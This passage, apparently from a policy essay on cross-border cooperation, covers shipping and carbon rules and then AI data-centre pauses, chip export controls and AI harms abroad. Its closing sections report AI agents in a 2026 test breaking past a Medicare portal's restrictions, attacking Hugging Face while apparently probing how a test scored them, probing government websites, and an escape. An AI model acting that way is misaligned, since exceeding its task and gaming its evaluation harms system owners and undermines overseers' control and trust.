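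But in December the members delayed adoption again, until October 2027. They also agreed to consider a weaker text, which Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes. The new text would start with one level of targets, but the figures are still blank. A shipping company that missed its target could invest in green projects and keep the returns, whereas the original framework would have made it pay into a fund. Ships would not have to comply before 2030.

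The shipping industry was not the main obstacle. *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (Schuler, 2026) reports that 107 shipping organisations asked governments before the December meeting to agree on a workable global framework. They expected a patchwork of national and regional rules without one. The European Union already charges ships for some of their emissions, so many owners faced either one carbon price or several.

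### A charge at the European border

Since January 2026 the European Union has applied a carbon charge to imports of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must buy certificates at the price that European factories pay for their emissions, though the first certificates go on sale only in 2027. The charge is a condition of selling into the EU market, so no foreign government has to agree to it.

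The charge is also starting very low. European factories still receive many emission permits free, and importers get a matching discount, which will shrink to nothing by 2034. Suppose making a tonne of steel emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, equal to the European benchmark, and the carbon price is €80 a tonne. The full charge would be €160, but for 2026 the importer owes only 2.5% of it, or €4. The charge is still too small and too recent to show how it will affect emissions.

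If the exporter has already paid a carbon price at home, the importer can deduct it. A government whose companies sell a lot of steel to Europe therefore has a reason to introduce its own carbon price and keep the revenue. But it may not need to do much, because a country with both clean and dirty steelworks can send the clean steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, which lowers the charge without lowering emissions.

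### The International Court of Justice

Vanuatu, a Pacific island state, led a campaign to have the International Court of Justice clarify states' duties to one another on climate change. In July 2025 the court advised unanimously that states have a legal duty to prevent significant harm to the climate. Countries must use their best efforts in setting and pursuing their Paris targets, and failing to control emissions from fossil fuels may break international law. A state that breaks the law may have to stop doing so and pay compensation. The duty comes partly from customary law, which applies whether or not a state has signed a treaty, so the United States cannot end it by leaving the climate convention.

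The opinion is not binding. Tuvalu said after the shipping talks in December 2026 that it might go to the court, according to Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships*. Tuvalu would have to find a defendant that accepts the court's jurisdiction, and the United States ended its general acceptance in the 1980s. The opinion may have more effect through national courts, which governments usually obey. In 2019, before the opinion, the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order that the government cut emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. But the case relied on the rights of people in the Netherlands, so it is an example of a public protecting itself.

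### Whether free riding explains the record

Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) argue in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* that free riding gets too much of the blame for weak climate policy. They reviewed statistics, archives and interviews with political elites, and found little evidence of free riding compared with how much the idea influences thinking about the problem. They see climate policy mainly as a conflict within each country between those who would gain from it and those who would lose. A coal company, for example, would oppose a carbon tax even if every other country had one.

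They reason that if free riding were the main problem, governments would match one another's policies and do little until a treaty stopped others from free riding. But they find that many governments acted before there was a binding treaty or after others had failed to act.

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, reply that standard models of free riding predict neither reciprocity nor inaction. In the earlier ten-state example, a state acting alone cuts 1 unit of pollution whether the other nine cut nothing or 10 units each. All ten states would therefore act without a treaty and none would respond to the others, yet each would cut only a tenth of what would be best for all. Action by itself is therefore not evidence against free riding. Melnick adds a model that allows a mixture of responses, in which some states free ride while others follow a leader.

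This reply saves the theory but makes it harder to test. In their rejoinder, *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023), Aklin and Mildenberger keep the burden of proof on those who think free riding matters. A better test would be whether countries with more to gain from their own cuts make larger ones, and Bättig and Bernauer found almost no sign that large countries did. There is also some evidence on what voters respond to. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (2023), Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger ran three experiments in ten large emitting countries and found that only unconditional pledges, not promises to act if others did, increased support for climate action abroad.

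The American record supports Aklin and Mildenberger. The United States joined the Paris Agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026. Over those ten years the party in power changed, but the country's share of the harm from its own emissions and its opportunity to free ride hardly did. Federica Genovese, in the collection *Navigating governance for transnational and planetary challenges* by Hartmann, Marino and colleagues, similarly attributes the growing backlash against the agreement to economic grievances over climate policy.

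But domestic conflict does not fully explain why even governments that want climate action mostly aim for less than would be best for the world. Free riding is a natural explanation. Domestic conflict and free riding can also reinforce each other, because a coal company that wants to avoid a tax can tell voters that China will not pay one.

### What a few famous treaties cannot prove

| Agreement | Harm at home for the main polluters | States that mattered most | Cost of restraint | Penalties or payments | What happened |
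|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur seals, 1911 | Large for the two breeding countries | 4 | Low | Shared catch, searches, threat to end the treaty | Hunting at sea largely stopped |
| Montreal, 1987 | Large | A few producers, later many users | Low | Trade restrictions, fund | CFCs almost eliminated |
| Helsinki, 1985 | Large in West Germany, smaller in Britain | About a dozen | Moderate | None | Sulphur fell steeply, mostly for other reasons |
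| Kyoto, 1997 | Disputed | A few large emitters | High | Weak penalty, tradable credits | Small cuts by members, while world emissions rose |
| Paris, 2015 | Disputed | A few large emitters | High but falling | No penalty, some aid | Slower growth in emissions, cause unclear |

The two clearest successes combined low costs, large benefits at home for the leading countries, and payments or penalties. So few cases cannot show which of these was essential. The Montreal Protocol, for example, might have worked without trade restrictions because substitutes were cheap. Harstad makes a similar point about climate treaties and turns to theoretical models because there are essentially only two cases to study.

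The choice of cases is also biased. Researchers study the Montreal Protocol because it succeeded and the Kyoto Protocol because it disappointed, but rarely study treaties that governments never tried to negotiate. If states attempt only the agreements they expect to keep, existing treaties will make cooperation look easier than it is. The labels in the table involve judgement too, because a restraint often looks cheap only after companies have found a substitute, and the treaty may have prompted them to look for one.

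### Voters, legislatures and condition 5

Condition 5 held for the countries that negotiated in Montreal, since no authority could bind them. They bound themselves anyway because the leading countries wanted the ban and put countries that stayed out at a disadvantage. Elected politicians helped, with the US Senate approving the protocol by 83 votes to 0 in 1988.

In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against signing any climate treaty that set limits for rich countries but not for developing ones, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The first objection is about free riding and the second about costs at home, so the vote is consistent with both sides of the debate over Aklin and Mildenberger's argument. The Senate has since accepted limits on some greenhouse gases, voting 69 to 27 in 2022 for an amendment to the Montreal Protocol that reduces hydrofluorocarbons, the warming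 gases that replaced many CFCs. American manufacturers supported the amendment because they expected to sell the next generation of substitutes.

The Senate also influenced the Paris Agreement without voting on it. Negotiators left the emission targets non-binding partly so that President Obama could join on his own authority. This brought the United States in, but it also let a later president leave as easily. The Senate had approved the 1992 convention, but the Trump administration still announced that the United States would withdraw from it. Legal scholars disagree about whether a president may withdraw from such a treaty unilaterally, but presidents have done so before. A legislature's consent therefore adds less credibility to an American promise than Harstad's argument about checks and balances would suggest.

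In Europe, voters and legislatures more often pushed for restraint. Public alarm about forests changed West German policy on acid rain, and the elected European Parliament and national ministers approved the border charge. European governments already had a regional authority that could adopt the charge, so they did not need a world authority.

Undemocratic governments can block treaties too. Saudi Arabia, which has no elected national legislature, opposed the shipping price alongside the United States. Hafner-Burton and Mildenberger point out in *Confronting Our Common Enemy* that interests that profit from carbon can capture policy in both democracies and autocracies, sometimes to very similar degrees. Saudi Arabia and the United States are among the largest oil producers, which explains their position on shipping better than their political systems do.

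## Whether AI compute, firms and researchers move when rules tighten

No treaty limits frontier AI development, so a country that restrains it has no promise that others will do the same. Under condition 4, other countries could undo the restraint by hosting the data centres, companies or researchers that leave, or by speeding up their own work. The most detailed evidence so far comes from the United States, where several states moved to pause data centre construction in 2026.

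### Where the compute is

In 2025 researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI development, estimated that the United States hosted about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they could identify, and China about 15%. These shares are rough because the researchers thought their list covered only 10% to 20% of the world's total. The shares are also based on where the chips are, and the users may be in another country. A Chinese company can train a model on chips in Malaysia, and an American company can serve customers in Brazil from Virginia.

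AI models can be trained far from their users because nobody is waiting for an answer during training. The chips training a model constantly exchange results, so developers usually put them close together on a site with a great deal of electricity, but that site can be almost anywhere. When training ends, the developer only has to send the finished model to the places that will run it. A model with a trillion internal numbers, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can move in less than half an hour.

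Training AI systems is easier to relocate than running some AI services, and training is also what produces more capable systems. A signal takes at least 0.15 seconds to travel by cable from Virginia to Malaysia and back. This delay hardly matters to someone asking a chatbot for a long report, but it could spoil a spoken conversation. Some governments also require data to stay within their territory (Tom's Hardware, *Trump wants to ban US companies from building overseas data centers*), which may tie a service to a place more firmly than the delay does.

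### American states pause construction

On 14 July 2026 New York became the first US state to temporarily ban large new data centres. Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026) reports that the ban lasts a year and covers centres using at least 50 megawatts. That is enough power for roughly 35,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, said data centres threatened to raise electricity bills and deplete natural resources. Digital Realty, which operates data centres, replied that the ban would probably push investment out of the state.

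Texas followed on 3 August, although its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had once wanted the state to be the centre of AI development. He stopped new data centres from connecting to the grid until regulators had audited them. According to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026), large electricity users had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and about 90% of the requests came from data centres. Developers will probably never build most of this. Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers* puts planned capacity in Texas at 88.4 gigawatts, based on the company's own project list. In September Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits, as National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026) describes.

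The harms the two governors named were higher bills, strained power grids and water shortages, most of which fall on people who can vote in the state. Condition 2 hardly applies to such harms, and both governments acted even though investment might go elsewhere. Neither governor was trying to stop AI systems from harming people abroad.

Data centres then became an issue in the elections of 3 November. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned them, according to Associated Press' *AI Data Centers Took a Beating* (2026). Democrats won the governorships of Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa and Nevada from the Republicans, and the winners in Texas, Georgia and Ohio had promised some kind of pause. Cleanview counts nine states whose governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause. Those states hold 41% of the country's planned data-centre capacity.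 Voters also favoured limits in 53 of the 54 local ballot measures decided by 20 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026).

It is less clear how much data centres influenced the elections for governor. Associated Press says they were not among the top issues for most voters, who cared more about the cost of living. But The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* mentions an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Both could be true, because a voter can call several issues major. Candidates' behaviour is perhaps better evidence. In Wisconsin, the Democrat David Crowley opposed a moratorium until his Republican opponent attacked him over data centres, then supported one and won. Competition for votes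 pushed him towards stricter rules, although states competing for investment would be expected to weaken theirs.

A pause can also end quickly. In mid-November, after Abbott had lost to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa, Texas regulators resumed processing environmental permits for data centres. They said the grid operator had finished collecting information about the projects' effects on communities, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The operator had not yet published its findings. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that SpaceX then received an air pollution permit for a $24 billion data centre. Hinojosa had promised to impose a moratorium when she took office in January, which gave developers a strong reason to get their permits before then.

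### Where the stalled projects may go

The pauses are too recent to show much relocation. Data centre construction in the United States rose 48% between December 2025 and June 2026, according to The National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026), but that was before New York acted. Even a long pause would have little effect on the capacity due in 2027. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, estimate that in the 20 states with the most capacity due that year, developers had already started building about three quarters of it. They expect another 62.2 gigawatts across the country in 2028, most of which developers had not started building.

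For now there are only predictions. The investment adviser Gordon Johnson estimates that Hinojosa's victory puts about 13 gigawatts in Texas at immediate risk. *AI data centre boom is set for upheaval* (Doan, Ford and Eckhouse) quotes his view that projects with neither power nor permits will "probably go to Louisiana, Oklahoma or nowhere". A move to Louisiana or Oklahoma would be leakage within the United States, which is easier than leakage abroad because the developer keeps the same customers, currency and federal laws.

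Suppose a pause in Texas stops 10 gigawatts of data centers, and developers then build 4 gigawatts in Louisiana and 3 in Malaysia. Texans who were worried about their water get everything they wanted, but for people worried about what AI systems might do, the construction elsewhere offsets 70% of the pause.

The true figure depends on whether chips or electricity limits the industry. If chips are scarce, nearly every chip that cannot go to Texas will go somewhere else, and the pause will barely reduce the world's compute. If electricity is scarce, some chips will have no site with enough power to run them, and manufacturers may make fewer. Texas matters more in that case because few other places can supply so much power so soon.

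Some large technology companies may gain from a slowdown. Their shares rose after the elections, according to Financial Express' *US midterms shake up AI investments*, apparently because investors hoped the companies would spend less on new facilities, while shares in several Asian chip companies fell. A company that would lose customers if it cut spending alone might welcome a rule that also slows its competitors. But one day's share prices are weak evidence, and a rule that applies in only one state gives companies little assurance that their competitors will slow down too.

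### Projects abroad

Sunnucks's *Data center diaspora* reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced a $15 billion data centre programme in Malaysia the day after the elections. Alphabet probably planned the programme before the results were known, because finding the land, electricity and permits would take more than a day. It may have expected stricter rules at home or wanted to serve customers in Asia.

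Other projects abroad were under way long before any American state imposed a moratorium. The New Republic gives several examples from Latin America, and *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, in The National, describes large projects in the Gulf.

| Project | First announced | Likely attractions besides lighter rules |
|---|---|---|
| Google in Uruguay, about $850 million | 2024 | Renewable electricity, land |
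| Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, 1 gigawatt | May 2025 | Energy, state money |
| CloudHQ in Mexico, $4.8 billion | September 2025 | Cheap land, users across the border |
| Alphabet in Malaysia, $15 billion | November 2026 | Land, customers in Asia |

Governments abroad also want data centres for their own reasons. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns the AI company Humain, which aims for more than 6 gigawatts of capacity by 2034. Many governments and companies want their data and computing under local control, in case a foreign government cuts them off. A chief executive quoted by Sunnucks calls the movement of American projects abroad "diversification, not an exodus", partly because the capital, chips and customers are still mostly in the United States.

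The best evidence that the pauses caused a move would be a company that cancelled a site in Texas and ordered the same amount of power elsewhere. A new building abroad would not be enough on its own. Without such a case, researchers could compare orders before and after the summer of 2026, and check whether companies with many projects in the affected states moved more than companies with few. Other causes would still be hard to rule out. For example, after Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, developers built heavily in Johor, just across the border in Malaysia. Singapore's pause probably explains part of this, but Johor also had cheap land and later attracted Chinese customers who could not buy the best American chips.

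Moving a data centre can also move its local harms. In the Mexican state of Querétaro, residents have linked data centres to blackouts and water restrictions, although The New Republic notes that old infrastructure may be partly to blame. Mexico does not require operators to publish how much water or electricity they use. If a project leaves Texas for Querétaro, Texan voters will have protected their own water by shifting the demand to Mexico, as happened with battery recycling.

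### The threat of a "tremendous tax"

On 20 November President Trump said American companies would face "a tremendous tax" if they built AI data centres in other countries. The Associated Press's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* reports that he gave no details and had not yet told his officials. Only Congress can impose a tax, and Democrats were about to take control of both houses. Trump's stated reason was that China would otherwise "take all of them", not that the pauses would fail if developers could leave.

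A tax like this would nevertheless reduce leakage. Suppose a company can build a data centre for $10 billion in Ohio or $9 billion in Malaysia. If Ohio adds conditions that cost the company $500 million, moving abroad saves $1.5 billion. A $2 billion federal tax would make Malaysia more expensive than Ohio, even with Ohio's conditions. Ohio could then ask more of the company without losing the project to another country, though the company could still choose another state, such as Louisiana.

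Trump seems to have wanted communities to use this bargaining power to get money rather than to stop construction, since he urged them to make developers pay and not to "shut them off". Some developers were already offering large payments. One promised each household $10,000 if its project went ahead, according to Tom's Hardware. Such payments can compensate residents for noise and higher bills, but they don't help people in other countries whom the finished AI systems might harm.

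The tax would also not stop foreign companies from building data centres. If Saudi or Malaysian companies bought the chips, American AI developers might still be able to rent computing power abroad without owning data centres there. The threat therefore shows that a large state may try to prevent leakage, but it does not yet show that the attempt would work.

### Chinese companies and rented chips

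Export controls are better evidence on condition 4, because companies have had several years to respond to them. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. In October 2023 it extended the restriction to chips sent to other countries for companies headquartered in China. But it did not clearly forbid those companies from renting time on chips that others owned.

Many Chinese companies did so. In *EMERGENCY EDITION*, an interview ChinaTalk published in January 2025, the industry analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a leading customer of Oracle, Google and other cloud companies. He added that Malaysia had been adding about 3 gigawatts of data centre capacity over a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the biggest importers of advanced American chips,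 according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Chinese companies needed chips that a rule prevented them from buying for use in China. The timing and the customers make this a much clearer case of regulatory arbitrage than Alphabet's programme in Malaysia.

American policy was also inconsistent. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for chips, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, but four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. At the same time, it warned that renting out chips to train models for Chinese companies could be a sign of military use, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains. The warning made some rentals legally risky without banning them all.

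In November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule on "remote access" to these chips. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a foreign data centre that gives companies from China, or certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equal to about 758 H100 chips, counted across all data centres that are linked together. The rule works through the following steps:

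1. The seller asks the data centre who its customers are and who owns them.
2. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the government presumes that the seller knows about the forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt.
3. If the data centre later starts renting more than the limit to Chinese companies, it needs a licence itself, even though the chips are already installed.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says exporters will also need licences for many chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American companies can avoid this second requirement if they report on their chips.

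The limit would probably prevent a Chinese company from training the largest models this way, but not from training useful ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took 2.79 million hours of computing on H800 chips, which calculate about as fast as H100s. On 750 such chips, the same training would take about five months. Frontier developers now use far more compute than that.

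The new rule also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because chips that stay there have not been exported. A Chinese company might therefore move its work from Malaysia to Texas. American inspectors and courts could then reach the chips, but the company would still get its compute.

The rule may not survive in its present form either. The Commerce Department previously advised that renting out computing capacity was not subject to export controls, and it supported a bill that would let it control such rentals. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that the rule appears to claim more authority than the department had asserted before. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by late November. If a court decides that the department lacks this authority without the bill, Chinese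 companies could start renting again.

Chip controls show that leakage can be large and that a government can reduce it when an industry depends on a few suppliers. But this can be slow, and three years passed between the 2023 restriction and the new rule. The United States also had strong reasons to act because it was trying to restrain a rival. A government limiting its own companies for the sake of people abroad might put less effort into closing the gaps.

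### Threats to leave

Companies can also threaten to leave a place before it passes a law. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Two days later he said OpenAI had no plans to leave, and the company has since opened offices in several EU cities.

California had a similar argument in 2024 over SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. OpenAI opposed the bill, warning that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, mainly on the grounds that it regulated models by their size rather than by how they were used. In 2025 he signed a weaker law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. No leading developer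 is known to have moved its headquarters because of SB 53.

Moving its headquarters out of California might not have helped a company much. Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced SB 1047, pointed out that it would cover any developer that did business in the state, wherever it was based. To escape the bill, a company would have had to give up its customers there as well as its offices. Elon Musk announced in 2024 that he would move the headquarters of X and SpaceX from California to Texas, but the law he complained about concerned schools and transgender pupils, not AI.

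Companies have more often withheld products from a jurisdiction than left it. In 2024 Meta kept some of its models that process images out of the European Union, saying the rules there were too unpredictable. This denied European users the models, but Meta still trained and released them elsewhere.

Companies' threats to leave may have had an effect even though few companies carried them out. A legislature might weaken a bill because it believes a company will leave, and then the company has no reason to go. SB 53 could be an example, but legislators also had to satisfy a governor with other objections. Counting departures would miss this effect, so researchers would have to compare drafts and ask legislators why they changed them.

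### Researchers who cross borders

Frontier AI also depends on a fairly small number of skilled people. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In 2019, 59% of the top fifth worked in the United States and 11% in China. By 2022, the shares were 42% and 28%. Nearly half of the 2022 group earned their first degree in China, so the United States relies heavily on people who could choose to work elsewhere.

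More recent figures suggest that fewer AI researchers are moving to the United States, but that many of those already there stay. Stanford University's AI Index reported in 2026 that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the country had fallen by 89% since 2017. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace tracked 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

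Safety rules are an unlikely cause of either pattern. The decline began years before any American state regulated frontier AI, and China now offers many more good jobs in the field. Immigration policy has probably contributed too. In September 2025 the Trump administration introduced a $100,000 fee for many new H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners.

China has tried to keep AI researchers and entrepreneurs from leaving. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading ones to avoid travelling to the United States. The best-known case is Manus, a company founded in China that makes AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks for users). It moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. The Chinese government began reviewing the sale in January 2026. The Financial Times reported in March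 that two of the founders could not leave China during the review. The government blocked the deal in April.

Manus had moved its offices and much of its staff, but its founders were still Chinese citizens who sometimes travelled home. A state can therefore keep some power over a company after it leaves, particularly if the state is willing to stop people from leaving the country. A democracy would find this much harder to justify. If the United States limited AI development and some researchers wanted to continue in Abu Dhabi, the government could restrict what American chips and technology they used there, but a general ban on emigration would violate their rights.

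### Whether competition has loosened the rules

Governments may weaken their rules before anyone leaves. The European Union's AI Act sets special duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing whom to hire or who gets a loan. Companies were supposed to meet these duties from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices.

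The European Commission said the technical standards companies needed were not ready, and also presented the delay as a way to make Europe more competitive. Both reasons favoured a delay, so it is hard to tell how much competition contributed. The delay also provides little evidence about frontier AI, because the Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025 and stayed in place.

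Opponents of state AI laws in the United States have cited competition with China. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that his administration considered harmful to American leadership. But California's SB 53 took effect the following month, New York passed a similar law, and Illinois has moved in the same direction with a bill, SB 315. All three legislatures went ahead even though their states could lose business to states with lighter rules. Publishing a safety plan costs a large developer very little compared with training a model, so these laws fit the earlier argument that governments can regulate alone when a rule hardly slows development, but they don't show that a state would accept a rule that delayed its companies by six months.

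Anthropic's behaviour is clearer evidence for condition 4. Its 2023 safety policy committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 Semafor reported that the company had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning resembles Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a laggard that stops while the leader continues does nothing to reduce the danger. But if every company will pause only when it has a large lead, none will pause while several are close together.

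OpenAI paused twice in 2026 without waiting for its competitors, so competition evidently doesn't prevent all restraint. In August it announced that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September the Associated Press reported a further pause after OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites, and OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The incidents had damaged OpenAI's reputation and attracted the attention of American politicians, so the company had something to gain by stopping. It is less clear that it would have stopped if the only victims had been people in a country with no power over it.

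## AI harms across borders and what the harmed states could do

In June 2026, one of OpenAI's AI agents got into an Australian government website for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, and opened files that were not public. OpenAI is an American company, so Australia had little power over it and Australians had no vote on how it tested its agents. Their government didn't learn about the breach until September.

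### What happened to the Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages the government gave to parliament, says the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent tried to get non-public data from another Australian health agency and failed. It then went to a portal that researchers use for Medicare statistics, got past its restrictions, and retrieved public and non-public data. This happened on 18 June in California, which was early on 19 June in Australia.

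According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names but no patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". The delay caused more anger than the breach.

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
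| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal had a weakness | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears about it | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

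OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice that its agent had hacked an Australian government health portal, and another 29 to tell Australia. The government then took 14 days to tell the public. OpenAI found the breach only because it was reviewing billions of old test and training runs, which it began doing after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian government's own systems had not detected the agent, and that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised to find out why.

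OpenAI said it spent the 29 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It then emailed an address where the public reports security problems, and nobody read the email for a day and a half. Australia therefore depended on the company that had caused the harm to report it, and to do so in a way that somebody would notice.

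### Which powers Australia had

The main legal obstacle was proving intent, rather than the border. Australia's computer crime laws can apply to acts abroad that have results in Australia, but the basic offence of gaining access to restricted data requires a person who intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. OpenAI had asked its agent to do research and hadn't asked it to break in, and a court can't convict an agent. A company can also commit the offence, but prosecutors would have to show something like the company permitting or tolerating the access.

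Several Australian specialists wanted a prosecution anyway, according to Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a compilation of other outlets' reports, says the agent broke no current law, but the Associated Press found this unclear, according to Arab48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026). Head Topics adds that federal police told a parliamentary inquiry they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government could presumably have reported one, since the portal was its own. It may have doubted that the law applied, or not wanted a fight with a company whose investment it hoped to attract.

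OpenAI also had no clear duty to tell Australia anything. Australian law requires some organisations to report breaches of their own systems, but not to report that their software has broken into someone else's. California, where OpenAI is based, has a reporting law, SB 53, but it mostly covers incidents that involve death, injury or a risk of catastrophe. Developers send those reports to a Californian agency, which has no particular reason to pass them on to the Australian government.

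Parliament could at least ask questions in public. OpenAI faced a hearing in Sydney on 6 October, and that month OpenAI and its rival Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their AI agents. They acknowledged that reporting was currently voluntary, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. In November the government released almost 100 pages of correspondence after Senator Fatima Payman requested it. OpenAI had already apologised and promised an Australian task force to prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

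This pressure worked partly because OpenAI wants Australian customers. Albanese could complain directly to Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, but the leader of a poor country with few paying users might not get the same attention. It is hard to say whether the pressure changed how OpenAI tests its agents. News of a pause in training came the day after Australia revealed the breach, but reports linked the pause to a different escape and to agents that had probed US government websites.

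Australia could have taken its complaint to the US government instead. The best-known precedent involves a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes damaged crops and timber across the border in Washington State. Canada agreed to arbitration in 1935 and paid the United States $428,000 in all. The tribunal held that no state has the right to let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another state's territory, and it ordered controls on the smelter. But the United States would have to consent to arbitration, as Canada did, and it could argue that it knew nothing about the agent. Australia would also have had little reason to go to this trouble over a few files of aggregate statistics.

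### What Australia plans to change

On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review. The government plans a regulator that can penalise AI companies that breach safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. It expects to introduce the bill in 2027, and the law has not yet changed. On incident reporting, the review recommended only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this recommendation has no start date.

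A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to report the breach within five days of discovering it, Australia would have heard by about 17 August, more than three weeks earlier than it did. The deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach. A reporting duty could also discourage companies from looking for breaches if finding one could lead to a fine. The review seems to have anticipated this, since Head Topics says companies that report on time should get some protection from penalties.

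Another recommendation, described in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), is a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if it was responsible for developing a model that did harm and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent that harm. Prosecutors would no longer need to prove that anyone intended the agent to break in. Australia already has a similar offence for companies that fail to prevent the bribery of foreign officials. The new offence would also give companies a reason to watch their agents during tests, which might shorten the 54 days.

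Such a law would still be much easier to enforce against a company with an office and customers in Australia than against one with neither. If many countries passed their own versions, a company whose agents browse the whole internet might owe reports to dozens of governments under different deadlines. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet considered this problem when it set up the review, and its *Terms of Reference* mention Australia's work on a global approach to common standards for reporting incidents.

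### Hugging Face and a hacking campaign

Hugging Face runs a website where developers around the world share AI models and data. OpenAI's agents broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face noticed and announced the breach on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents that joined seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test scored them.

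Hugging Face is based in New York, so the victim this time was in the source state. OpenAI and the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research all published reports on the attack within seven weeks, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation. In the Medicare case, Australia published only the recommendations of its review. The difference fits condition 6, under which American politicians respond to harm at home. But the attack on Hugging Face was also much larger, and two incidents are too few to separate the effect of location from that of size.

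Both accidents are only weak evidence for condition 2. A smelter near a border can send most of its fumes abroad if the wind is right, but OpenAI's agents went wherever an answer seemed likely, and many of the internet's most useful systems are American. The agents probed US government websites, among others. So the United States has good reason to stop such accidents even if it gives no weight to the interests of Australians.

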